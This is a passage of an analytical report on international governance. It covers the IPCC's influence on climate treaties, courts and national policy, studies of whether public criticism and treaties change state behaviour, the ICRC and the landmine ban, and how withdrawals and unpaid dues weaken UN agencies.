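The usual reply is that consensus makes findings hard to dismiss. In 1995 governments would accept only that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on climate. In March 2023 governments, including those of oil exporters, agreed to open the synthesis summary by stating that human activities "have unequivocally caused global warming" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*, 2023). Even in 2014, a few months after Berlin, the Bulletin described the synthesis report's conclusions as surprisingly frank.

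So the reply is convincing for physical science, where government approval has slowed strong statements without stopping them. It is weak on who should cut emissions, because approval can't add authority to a chart that governments have deleted.

### Treaty negotiations and the 1.5°C report

The IPCC's influence is easiest to document in treaty texts, which often repeat its numbers. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's current deadlock, observers credit the fifth assessment with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming "well below 2C" and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

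The 1.5°C part owes more to politics. Small island states had campaigned for it for years, but the IPCC had done little to assess it when governments adopted it in 2015. The Paris conference then asked the IPCC for a special report, which found in 2018 that to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no *overshoot* (a temporary rise above the limit), the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach *net zero* around 2050. At net zero, people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

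Governments had set the goal themselves, and the report showed what meeting it would require. At the Glasgow summit in 2021, they wrote both figures into their joint decision. In Dubai in 2023, they included figures from the sixth assessment, among them a 60 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 2019 levels by 2035.

The Dubai decision concluded the first *global stocktake*, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the workshops and pushed back when countries made weak arguments. Governments then had to submit targets for 2035. If met in full, these would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent from 2025 levels. The Dubai decision included the IPCC's figure of 60 per cent, but most of the pledges did not reflect it. The IPCC's figure uses a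 different base year, but that explains little of the gap.

### Courts

A court can use the IPCC's findings to order a government to act, which the IPCC itself cannot do. In 2015, in a case brought by the campaign group Urgenda, a Dutch court ordered the government to cut the country's emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. That was the low end of the 25 to 40 per cent range for developed countries in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. The government did not dispute the science, and its existing policies would have cut emissions by 17 per cent at most. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019.

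The government then closed a coal power station in Amsterdam several years early, and emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level. The pandemic and a mild winter also helped reduce emissions, but written records link the IPCC's range to the court order and the order to the closure.

Germany's Constitutional Court gave a similar ruling in 2021. It relied on a national carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes, which government advisers had calculated from IPCC figures. The court found that the climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to people living after 2030. Within months, parliament moved the target date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, though an election was also approaching.

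The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states owe one another on climate change. The judges met IPCC authors in November 2024, before the hearings. In their advisory opinion of July 2025, they treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science and 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. They also found that states must set targets with stringent care, and that a state that fails to protect the climate may have to stop the breach and make reparation.

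The opinion does not bind anyone, but it will probably influence national judges, who can cite it in cases where they have the power to give orders. This depends on independent courts, so it works better in the Netherlands and Germany than in Russia or Saudi Arabia.

### Domestic politics

Dozens of governments adopted net-zero targets after the 2018 report, but timing alone is weak evidence that the report prompted all of them. Sweden had passed its net-zero law in 2017, and the Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. China announced its 2060 target in September 2020, but it has not published a record like Britain's that ties the decision to the IPCC.

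The British case is much clearer. A week after the report came out, ministers wrote to the UK's official climate advisers to ask whether the existing target, an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050, was still enough. The advisers recommended net zero in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. The report gave ministers who wanted change a reason to reopen a settled target. It probably did not make them want change, since ministers who wanted none need not have asked.

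Campaigners also used the report, although it cannot have started Greta Thunberg's school strike, which began in August 2018, two months before publication. The Panel controls every line of its summary but has almost no influence over how people interpret it. Activists later turned the 2030 figure into a warning that the world had "twelve years" left, which the IPCC never said.

### Emissions and the gap

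Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. In October 2026 UNEP, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, concluded that warming will unavoidably pass 1.5°C, at least temporarily. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), keeping the overshoot as small as possible would require cutting emissions from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Current pledges, if fully carried out, would cut them by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030. UNEP expects warming of 2.6°C under the pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

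UNEP puts the emissions gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes, even if countries meet the pledges that depend on outside help. For staying below 2°C, the gap is 6 billion. UNEP changed the scenario it measures against this year. Against the older 1.5°C scenario, which assumed that cuts began in 2020, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from dropping the harder target.

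The IPCC may still have had an effect, because emissions might have been higher without it. Emissions growth slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but solar and wind power have also spread faster than even optimists forecast. Nobody has worked out how much of the slowdown is due to the IPCC.

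Emissions can also fall for reasons unrelated to climate policy. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, partly because of a 1.9 per cent fall in oil emissions. The researchers think the fall in oil emissions was probably a short-term response to the war in Iran.

### The fight over the seventh assessment

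The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when its three main reports should appear. In earlier cycles they settled this within two years. They disagree over whether all three reports should be ready by November 2028, when the second global stocktake ends at the COP33 climate summit.

Delegates meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed seven proposals to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four with their dates.

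| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Ready before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | All but mitigation |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | Physical science only |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They argue that a tight schedule shuts out scientists and officials from poorer countries, who need more time to publish research and review drafts. Saudi Arabia objected to a work plan driven by "the political priorities of a select group". India added that the IPCC has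 purposes beyond the stocktake, and that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, before most of the reports could be ready even on the faster options.

The complaint about participation has substance. When the talks moved online in December, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten could take part. But many of the countries with the fewest resources are asking for the faster timetable. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but called some of the comments on inclusivity legitimate. Her assessment seems fair. The effort some governments put into the schedule also suggests that they expect the reports to matter, since they would gain nothing by delaying a document that nobody will use.

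Others worry about the IPCC's independence. IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* reports that many delegates at the 2025 meeting in Lima feared governments were micromanaging the Bureau.

The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, and it also failed to agree on a budget. Without a 2027 budget, the secretariat could not have used the money it already had for authors' meetings or everyday work. Governments reached a deal early on 4 December. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting describes the deal as a partial budget, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, calling the announcement "misleading" because the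 work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

Governments will next consider the timetable at a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned that all three reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided by the end of 2026, so the later reports will probably miss it. The physical science report is due by May 2028 under every option. The mitigation report, from the working group whose charts governments removed in Berlin, is most at risk of missing the stocktake.

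## Does public criticism change what states do?

Individual cases rarely show what criticism achieves on its own. The WHO's public criticism of China over SARS, for example, came alongside a loss of visitors and a Chinese doctor's disclosures. Researchers have therefore compared many countries over many years, mostly on human rights, where few other pressures could explain a change in behaviour. Hathaway points out in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) that a government that mistreats its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they have little incentive to enforce the treaties it breaks.

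### Why the effect is hard to measure

Worse offenders attract more criticism, so a simple comparison will show that criticised governments are more brutal than others, even if the criticism does some good. Comparing the same government before and after criticism can make the criticism look more effective than it was, because critics often speak up after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been less bad anyway.

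The selection problem also affects treaties, because a government that has already given up torture can join a convention against it without changing what it does. Other governments may sign because their record is bad and they want to improve their image.

Criticism can also increase the number of abuses that are recorded, because journalists and investigators look harder once a country is in the news. A rising count may therefore reflect only better information.

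Researchers can't randomly choose which governments the UN condemns, so they use other methods to estimate the effect of criticism. They can control for other causes of abuse, such as civil war. They can look for an *instrument*, something that makes criticism more likely but has no other effect on how a government behaves. Or they can run a survey experiment, which randomly assigns people to read different things but measures their opinions, not what governments do.

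### Repression after public criticism

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first worldwide statistical study of shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded criticism from the campaign group Amnesty International, two news magazines (*Newsweek* and *The Economist*) and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then measured two kinds of abuse a year later: political terror (killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and the denial of political rights, such as free elections.

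Terror rarely fell after criticism, and some forms of it rose. On a torture scale from 0 to 2, where higher is worse, each additional kind of critic was associated with a score 0.047 higher the next year. A country criticised by all three would therefore score about 0.14 higher than a similar country criticised by none. The difference is small, and the broader measure of terror showed no clear change when all three critics were combined. Political rights tended to improve after criticism, but in the main analysis that result could have been due to chance.

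Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons for the contrast. A government can hold an election or pass a law more easily than it can control every police officer and prison guard. Some leaders may also use violence to cancel out the reforms they make under pressure. In Zimbabwe in 2008, Robert Mugabe's government held an election, and his supporters beat and persecuted the opposition until its candidate withdrew.

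The results could arise simply because critics target brutal governments, so Hafner-Burton controlled for each country's earlier repression, wealth, population, wars and level of democracy. Criticism also followed abuse less closely than one might expect. In 2000, only three of the eleven countries with the worst terror score were among Amnesty's ten main targets, which included Britain and the United States.

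She also tried instrumental variables, including the size of a country's armed forces and how often it missed votes in the UN General Assembly. In the analysis of terror, these predicted criticism poorly, and the apparent increase in terror was no longer statistically significant. The size of an army is also very likely to be connected to repression directly, not only through criticism. The study is therefore good evidence that exposure does not reliably stop torture, but much weaker evidence that exposure causes it.

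Franklin's *Shame on You* (2008) found a more hopeful result. It examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments repressed later challenges less after human rights criticism. The two studies may disagree because Franklin tracked how governments responded to particular challenges, while Hafner-Burton used a yearly score for each country. A government might restrain its police at a demonstration that foreigners are watching but continue to torture prisoners.

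### Joining a human rights treaty

Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women's representation in politics. Members of treaties in these areas generally did not have better records than their wealth, wars, level of democracy and past conduct would predict. Of her ten main results for worldwide treaties, eight were too weak to distinguish from zero, and the other two, on genocide and torture, linked membership to worse records. Among fully democratic countries, membership was sometimes associated with better practices.

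Most of Hathaway's analyses partly compare each country with itself before and after joining a treaty. This controls for fixed differences between members and non-members, but not for changes that coincide with joining, such as a new government that both signs treaties and faces more unrest. Hathaway accepts that worse offenders may be more inclined to join, and that outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined.

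Her explanation is that governments receive credit for taking a position. If ratifying a treaty is easy and hardly anyone checks whether governments comply, a government can ratify to relieve the pressure for more difficult reform. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, similarly write that ratification is often "a matter of window dressing".

The scores behind all these results may be misleading. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, looking harder and counting more acts as abuse. A government could therefore improve and keep the same score. Once Fariss corrected for this, ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better records instead of worse ones. The correction relies on assumptions about how standards changed, but it seriously challenges the claim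 that treaties make repression worse.

Beth Simmons gave treaties more credit in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). To account for states that join treaties they already intend to follow, she used instrumental variables such as a country's legal tradition and how hard its constitution makes ratification. She found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor settled dictatorships. Stable democracies had fewer abuses left to correct, and in a harsh dictatorship nobody could safely take the government to court. In the countries in between, lawyers and campaigners had a reason to use the treaty and some chance of winning.

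Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, report growing evidence that human rights laws work best in democracies, including new ones, or where citizens' groups are active. They find this discouraging because the worst abusers are usually neither democratic nor tolerant of such groups.

### A ranking with sanctions behind it

The most encouraging evidence for public pressure comes from laws against human trafficking, the trade in people for forced labour or sex, which governments could pass fairly easily. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report on trafficking that places countries in three tiers, and since 2004 it has also had a watch list for those close to the bottom. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), studied whether countries then made all forms of trafficking a crime.

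Between 2000 and 2011, countries included in the US report on trafficking were an estimated 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely as other countries to criminalise it in a given year, if they had not already done so. Countries on the report's watch list were also more likely to pass such a law. Fewer than 10 per cent of states had criminalised trafficking before the United States began its monitoring, and about 70 per cent eventually did.

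The United States might have chosen to criticise countries that were about to change their laws anyway. Kelley and Simmons checked this and found that a country's inclusion in the report depended mainly on how much trafficking it had and how much information was available. Criticised countries tended to be more corrupt and less free, which would make reform harder. But they also had more anti-trafficking groups and had more often ratified a UN agreement requiring the same law. The main analysis allowed for such differences, though Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that statistics of this kind cannot prove what caused the laws.

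The ranking also had material leverage behind it. A country with a low ranking could lose some of its US aid, although exemptions meant that it rarely did. The threat of sanctions may still have mattered, because a threat can work without being carried out. After Honduras received a middling ranking in 2004, one of its newspapers urged the government to act, both because the country might lose American cooperation and because the government had a moral duty. Governments may well have had both reasons in mind.

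Passing an anti-trafficking law does not necessarily reduce the number of victims. Kelley and Simmons measured whether states had such laws because anyone can check this, and they admit that passing a law is easier than enforcing it. Politics can also damage the credibility of the State Department's rankings. *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* (Enos, 2015) describes the suspicion that followed when the department raised the rankings of Malaysia and Cuba without obvious justification.

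### Criticism from friends and rivals

Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between the government making it and the government accused. An ally's complaint is more credible because the ally risks something by making it, and the accused government has a relationship to protect. When the critic is a rival, the complaint looks like an attempt to do damage, and a leader can win support at home by defying it.

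But governments criticise their rivals more readily than their friends. Terman explains in Public Seminar that a government may criticise to please its own voters or to lower a rival's standing, so it has reason to continue even when the target's behaviour gets worse. Shaming is therefore most common between rivals, where it is least likely to work. If so, a study of all criticism mostly measures the effect of rivals' criticism, and its average is weak evidence of what a well-placed ally could achieve.

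To test this, Terman combined cross-national data with case studies and survey experiments. According to Keen's (2025) review of the book, American respondents generally supported human rights criticism until their own country became the target. Reading criticism of the United States made them less willing to campaign on the issue. Respondents were randomly assigned to read the criticism, so this result cannot be explained by the worst offenders attracting the most criticism. However, the experiment measured citizens' immediate reactions, and a government might respond differently to months of pressure.

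Uganda is Terman's clearest example of a backlash. A 2009 bill proposed severe penalties for homosexuality, including death in some versions, and Western governments condemned it. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of independence, and parliament passed it in December 2013. President Yoweri Museveni, who seems to have preferred a milder solution, signed it two months later. Terman quotes a Ugandan journalist who thought Museveni signed because of Barack Obama's public threat. A court annulled the law on procedural grounds in August 2014, but parliament passed another harsh one in 2023.

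Western donors also suspended aid to Uganda, so the effect of criticism can't be separated from the effect of the aid cuts. Material pressure can provoke the same defiance, and a leader can blame foreigners for the hardship it causes.

Withholding criticism can also do harm. Keen found that outsiders' reluctance to criticise Sudan's government during the famine of the late 1980s was deeply damaging, and that public exposure eventually helped to end the famine. Sudan then moved away from its Western partners, who lost influence over it.

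### Criticism compared with penalties

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the widest review of whether treaties work. Hoffman describes it in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. The team searched 24,096 records, found 224 statistical studies, and based its combined estimates on the 82 stronger ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. The combined evidence showed no measurable benefit in the other five areas: the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security.

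The review also compared how treaties were designed. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for bodies that mainly inspect and report.

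This finding deserves some caution because the review converted each study's result into a measure of how confidently researchers could tell an effect from zero, and a large sample can produce a high value even when the effect is small. Combining studies also does not remove their selection problems. States decide which treaties will have penalties, and they may accept penalties most readily in treaties they already intend to keep. The review may also not fully separate enforcement from shaming, because the team's original plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed naming and shaming as a kind of enforcement alongside fines.

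Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force, which supports the idea that moral pressure matters. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. It is also possible that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, avoided selection by asking officials about an imaginary organisation. They invited about 12,000 staff of 35 organisations, including the IAEA but not the WHO, and 978 answered the question. Each official read a description of the organisation with four features set at random, then judged how far its member states would comply. The table shows how much each change raised the rating on a scale from −2 to 2.

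| Feature | Basic version | Alternative version | Change in expected compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Naming and shaming | Economic sanctions | +0.17 |
| Decisions | A few powerful members dominate | Every member can take part | +0.15 |
| Checking | States report on themselves | The organisation also uses inspections and other sources | +0.08, possibly chance |
| Expertise | In-house staff only | Staff work with outside experts | +0.06, possibly chance |

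Fair decision-making therefore mattered almost as much to these officials as the choice between shaming and sanctions. This fits Franck's theory of legitimacy, and the survey could separate the effect of fairness from that of penalties, which is seldom possible in real cases. But the effects are small, and together the four features explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in the answers. Only 8.4 per cent of those invited took the survey. Its main limitation is that it measured what officials expect states to do rather than what states actually do. It also did not include an organisation that ignores violations, so it cannot show whether shaming works better than no response.

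### The Red Cross and the value of silence

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private Swiss organisation with duties under the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war, gains much of its influence by not shaming anyone. In a war between states, the conventions give its staff the right to visit prisoners of war. In a civil war it can only offer to do so, and the government may refuse.

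Delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ask to see every prisoner, talk to them in private, record their names and come back later. They report what they find only to the authorities holding the prisoners, so a commander can let them in without expecting their findings to appear in a newspaper or in court. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that it could not make the ICRC's staff testify, because people who feared their evidence might stop letting them into prisons.

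The same secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to measure how well the method works. A rare leak revealed that in October 2003 delegates visited Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, saw prisoners kept naked in dark cells, and complained to the officers in charge. Despite the complaint, guards continued to abuse prisoners there in the following weeks. A criminal investigation began in January 2004, after an American soldier handed over photographs, and the scandal became public that April.

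The ICRC does speak out if private appeals have failed, the violations are serious and repeated, and publicity would help the victims. It publicly condemned Myanmar's military government in June 2007. Its prison visits there had stopped about 18 months earlier because officials wanted to send their own people along, so it had less to lose by speaking out. Neither quiet persuasion nor public criticism restored access for years, and visits resumed only in 2013, after a change of government.

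### The ban on landmines

In the 1990s the ICRC publicly joined hundreds of campaign groups in calling for a ban on anti-personnel mines, which can kill civilians decades after a war. Canada invited governments to write a treaty outside the usual UN forum, where any major military power could have blocked it. Governments signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states have joined, although it has no sanctions for members that break it.

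The stigma against antipersonnel mines also influenced some states that did not join the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Few governments now admit to exporting the mines, and in 2014 the United States, which never joined, said it would use them only to defend South Korea. But American restraint had other causes, since Congress had already banned exports in 1992 and the US military had other weapons. It was also easy to reverse. The United States dropped the limit in 2020, restored it in 2022, and agreed in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine.

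Russia, another non-member, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty, arguing that they needed every available means of slowing an invasion. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which is also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

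Five states have left a treaty with more than 160 members. Most members were never tempted to lay mines, so their continued membership is little evidence of the norm's strength. Members that fear a Russian invasion are a better test, and most of those on Russia's European border have left. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. It hosted the final negotiations and had made the ban part of its foreign policy, so it had more to lose by leaving.

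Campaigners, the UN and the ICRC all criticised the withdrawals, but the criticism was unlikely to succeed. The five governments had strong support at home (the Finnish parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave), and acting together made each of them less isolated. The United States, the ally they relied on most for protection, had never accepted the ban. Finland and Poland had joined the ban only in 2012.

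The norm did affect how they left. All five gave formal notice, waited the required six months, and promised to keep to the other laws of war. They still wanted others to see them as lawful, but their fear of invasion mattered more.

### When criticism is likely to work

Criticism is most likely to succeed when a government gives up little by complying. A government can outlaw trafficking without endangering its hold on power, whereas a leader who stops torturing opponents might lose office. Finland kept to the landmine ban for 13 years, then abandoned it when the government changed its estimate of how much the ban weakened the country's defences. An international body therefore cannot assume that a state which has given way on small matters will do so on large ones.

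Public criticism also works better when people inside the country want the same change. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism by human rights organisations had a substantial effect when domestic groups were present or when other governments and international organisations joined in. Fateh Azzam, a former UN human rights official, recommends in openDemocracy's *On human rights, how assertive can the UN be?* that citizens' groups send the UN their own reports alongside their government's. These reports give local campaigners a larger audience and the UN information that the government might leave out. This approach is least useful where the government has already jailed or banned such groups.

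To change what a government does, criticism has to come from someone the government values. Allies are usually in the best position to criticize, but they are reluctant to do so. An international body can help if the government considers it impartial, because an ally can then cite the body's finding instead of making the accusation itself. A government that already regards the body as its rivals' tool will dismiss the finding as it would dismiss criticism from those rivals.

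Finally, others must be able to see whether the conduct has changed. Anyone can read a new law, but torture happens in secret, and the ICRC often learns about it only by promising not to publish. Visible conduct is easier to criticise, but also easier to improve for show. If Hafner-Burton is right that some leaders offset reforms with hidden violence, a body that judges them only by elections and laws could record progress while prisoners are treated worse.

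## Why have UN agencies struggled to bind states?

A state that finds an international rule burdensome can refuse to agree to it, or can leave or stop funding the agency that oversees it. The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions. A state may also control the information that would show whether it had broken the rule. These obstacles usually operate together, but a few cases show one of them almost on its own.

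### States have to agree to the rules

Two climate treaties show how the need for states' consent can weaken commitments. In the United States, a president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty in the usual way. The Senate unanimously approved the 1992 climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but only for rich countries. President Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. American critics objected mainly that it exempted China, India and other large developing countries, so the binding limits were not the only obstacle.

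The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement knew that another treaty with binding targets would probably fail in the US Senate, so they required each state to choose and submit a target but not to meet it. On the last day of talks, the United States had "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emission cuts. President Obama then joined without a Senate vote. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), he held that the Agreement placed no binding legal obligations on the United States.

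When a body decides by consensus, any member can block any later change. One example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with military uses. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the group's control lists.

A state can also join a treaty on special terms by entering a *reservation*. The WHO's founders left a withdrawal clause out of its constitution because they wanted every country to take part in fighting disease. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for the current financial year. The WHO accepted this condition, and no other member has one like it.

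### States can leave

Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission shows how a state can escape a rule by leaving the body that made it. In 1982 the Commission's members voted to stop commercial whaling. No member has a veto, and Japan repeatedly failed to win enough votes to lift the ban. It announced in December 2018 that it would leave, and in July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. But leaving also meant giving up its Antarctic hunt, which it had carried out under the treaty's exemption for scientific research.

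Such departures are rare. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. About half of the states that left later returned. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, which extends the data to 2026, finds no increase in withdrawals over the past 10 to 15 years. But the count treats a small state leaving a timber organisation the same as the United States leaving the WHO, so recent withdrawals could have done more damage than earlier ones without being more frequent.

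States are more likely to leave an international organisation when their aims have diverged from those of other members, or when their power is declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to design a stronger body, but the selection problem applies here too, because governments that would resent enforcement may never have joined.

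A state can also influence an organisation by threatening to leave, though states carry out only about one in ten of these threats. In 2018, the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, and stayed after winning lower costs. A powerful state that does leave can lead others to do the same. The United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017.

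#### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). Several other departures were already under way. The table shows the most important departures for health, science and climate.

| Body or treaty | What the United States did | Date of effect | Legal position in December 2026 |
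|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Gave notice on 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | No longer a party |
| WHO | Announced its withdrawal on 20 January 2025 | 22 January 2026, according to the United States | Disputed, because it has not paid its dues |
| UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | Announced its withdrawal in July 2025 | 31 December 2026 | Still a member until then |
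| IPCC | Ordered its withdrawal on 7 January 2026 | None, because no formal procedure exists | Still eligible to take part as a member of the UN |
| 1992 climate convention | Gave notice on 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | Still a party until then |

The dates for the two climate treaties come from the UN Secretary-General's notices, *United States of America* (United Nations, 2025) and its 2026 successor. US courts have never settled whether a president can leave a Senate-approved treaty without asking the Senate again.

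The list of 66 is less sweeping than it looks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Some of the other bodies on the list, such as the UN University, do not have states as members. The United States is staying in the UN, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes.

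The dispute over the US withdrawal from the WHO shows how weakly legal membership can bind a state. In the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US government said it had left because the WHO had mishandled COVID-19, had failed to reform and was susceptible to political influence. In a report published two days earlier, the WHO's Director-General had argued that members need not accept the withdrawal until the US paid the $260.6 million it owed for 2024 and 2025, according to *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026). The State Department said the US would not pay.

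In May 2026 the WHO's members agreed to suspend the United States' vote from May 2027 if it still had not paid its debt. Losing a vote is little threat to a government that has stopped attending. The same penalty worked better on Iran, which paid enough of its arrears to keep its vote, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*.

Argentina announced its own withdrawal from the WHO in February 2025. It had no reservation to rely on, so it cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some circumstances lets a state leave a treaty that has no exit clause (Think Global Health, *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*). In May 2026 the Health Assembly took note of the announcement and decided to take no further action for the time being. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal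 From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) compares this with the treatment of seven Soviet-bloc states that tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. The WHO called them inactive members and later let them return without joining again. The lack of an exit clause therefore makes it easier for a state to come back, but doesn't force it to attend or pay while it is away.

At the IPCC, the American withdrawal mostly means staying away. In March 2025 the United States missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988. It nominated no authors for the seventh assessment, although 55 authors from American institutions are taking part by other routes. The government has given up its say over the wording of the summaries.

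### States control the money

A member can withhold its UN dues and keep its seat. Members are legally required to pay these *assessed contributions*, which the UN calculates mainly from national income. The United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget and China 20 per cent. At the end of September 2026, American arrears were $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). Some of the peacekeeping debt is much older than the current government, because in 1994 Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent, below what the UN charges.

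Late payment by its largest contributors leaves the UN unable to plan. In the spring, the United States owed $2.04 billion to the regular budget and China owed $429 million. The United States has not stopped paying altogether, and *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*, in The Jerusalem Post, describes its next planned payment. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the General Assembly cut the 2026 regular budget by about 7 per cent, to $3.45 billion, and that some 2,900 posts were eliminated on 1 January. In July the UN's controller said that the regular budget did not have enough cash to last beyond August.

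One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, including money it had never received because some members hadn't paid. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, or about 13 per cent of its regular budget for 2026. On 30 June the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, during which the UN will return only money it actually has.

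Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose unpaid dues reach two years' worth can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The article does not apply to the Security Council, so a permanent member would keep its veto however much it owed.

The WHO relies even less on dues, which covered only about 16 per cent of its budget in 2020–21. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, which donors usually *earmark* for a particular programme or country. For 2024–25 the United States owed $260.6 million in dues and had promised another $490 million in voluntary contributions, according to *US officially out of WHO, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars unpaid*. The United States could therefore withdraw almost two-thirds of its expected support without breaking any membership rule.

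After the United States announced its departure, the WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. In January 2026 it still lacked about $1 billion of that reduced budget. To make its income more secure, member states set a goal in 2022 of raising dues to half of the base budget by 2030–31, and in May 2025 they approved a 20 per cent increase in dues, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported.

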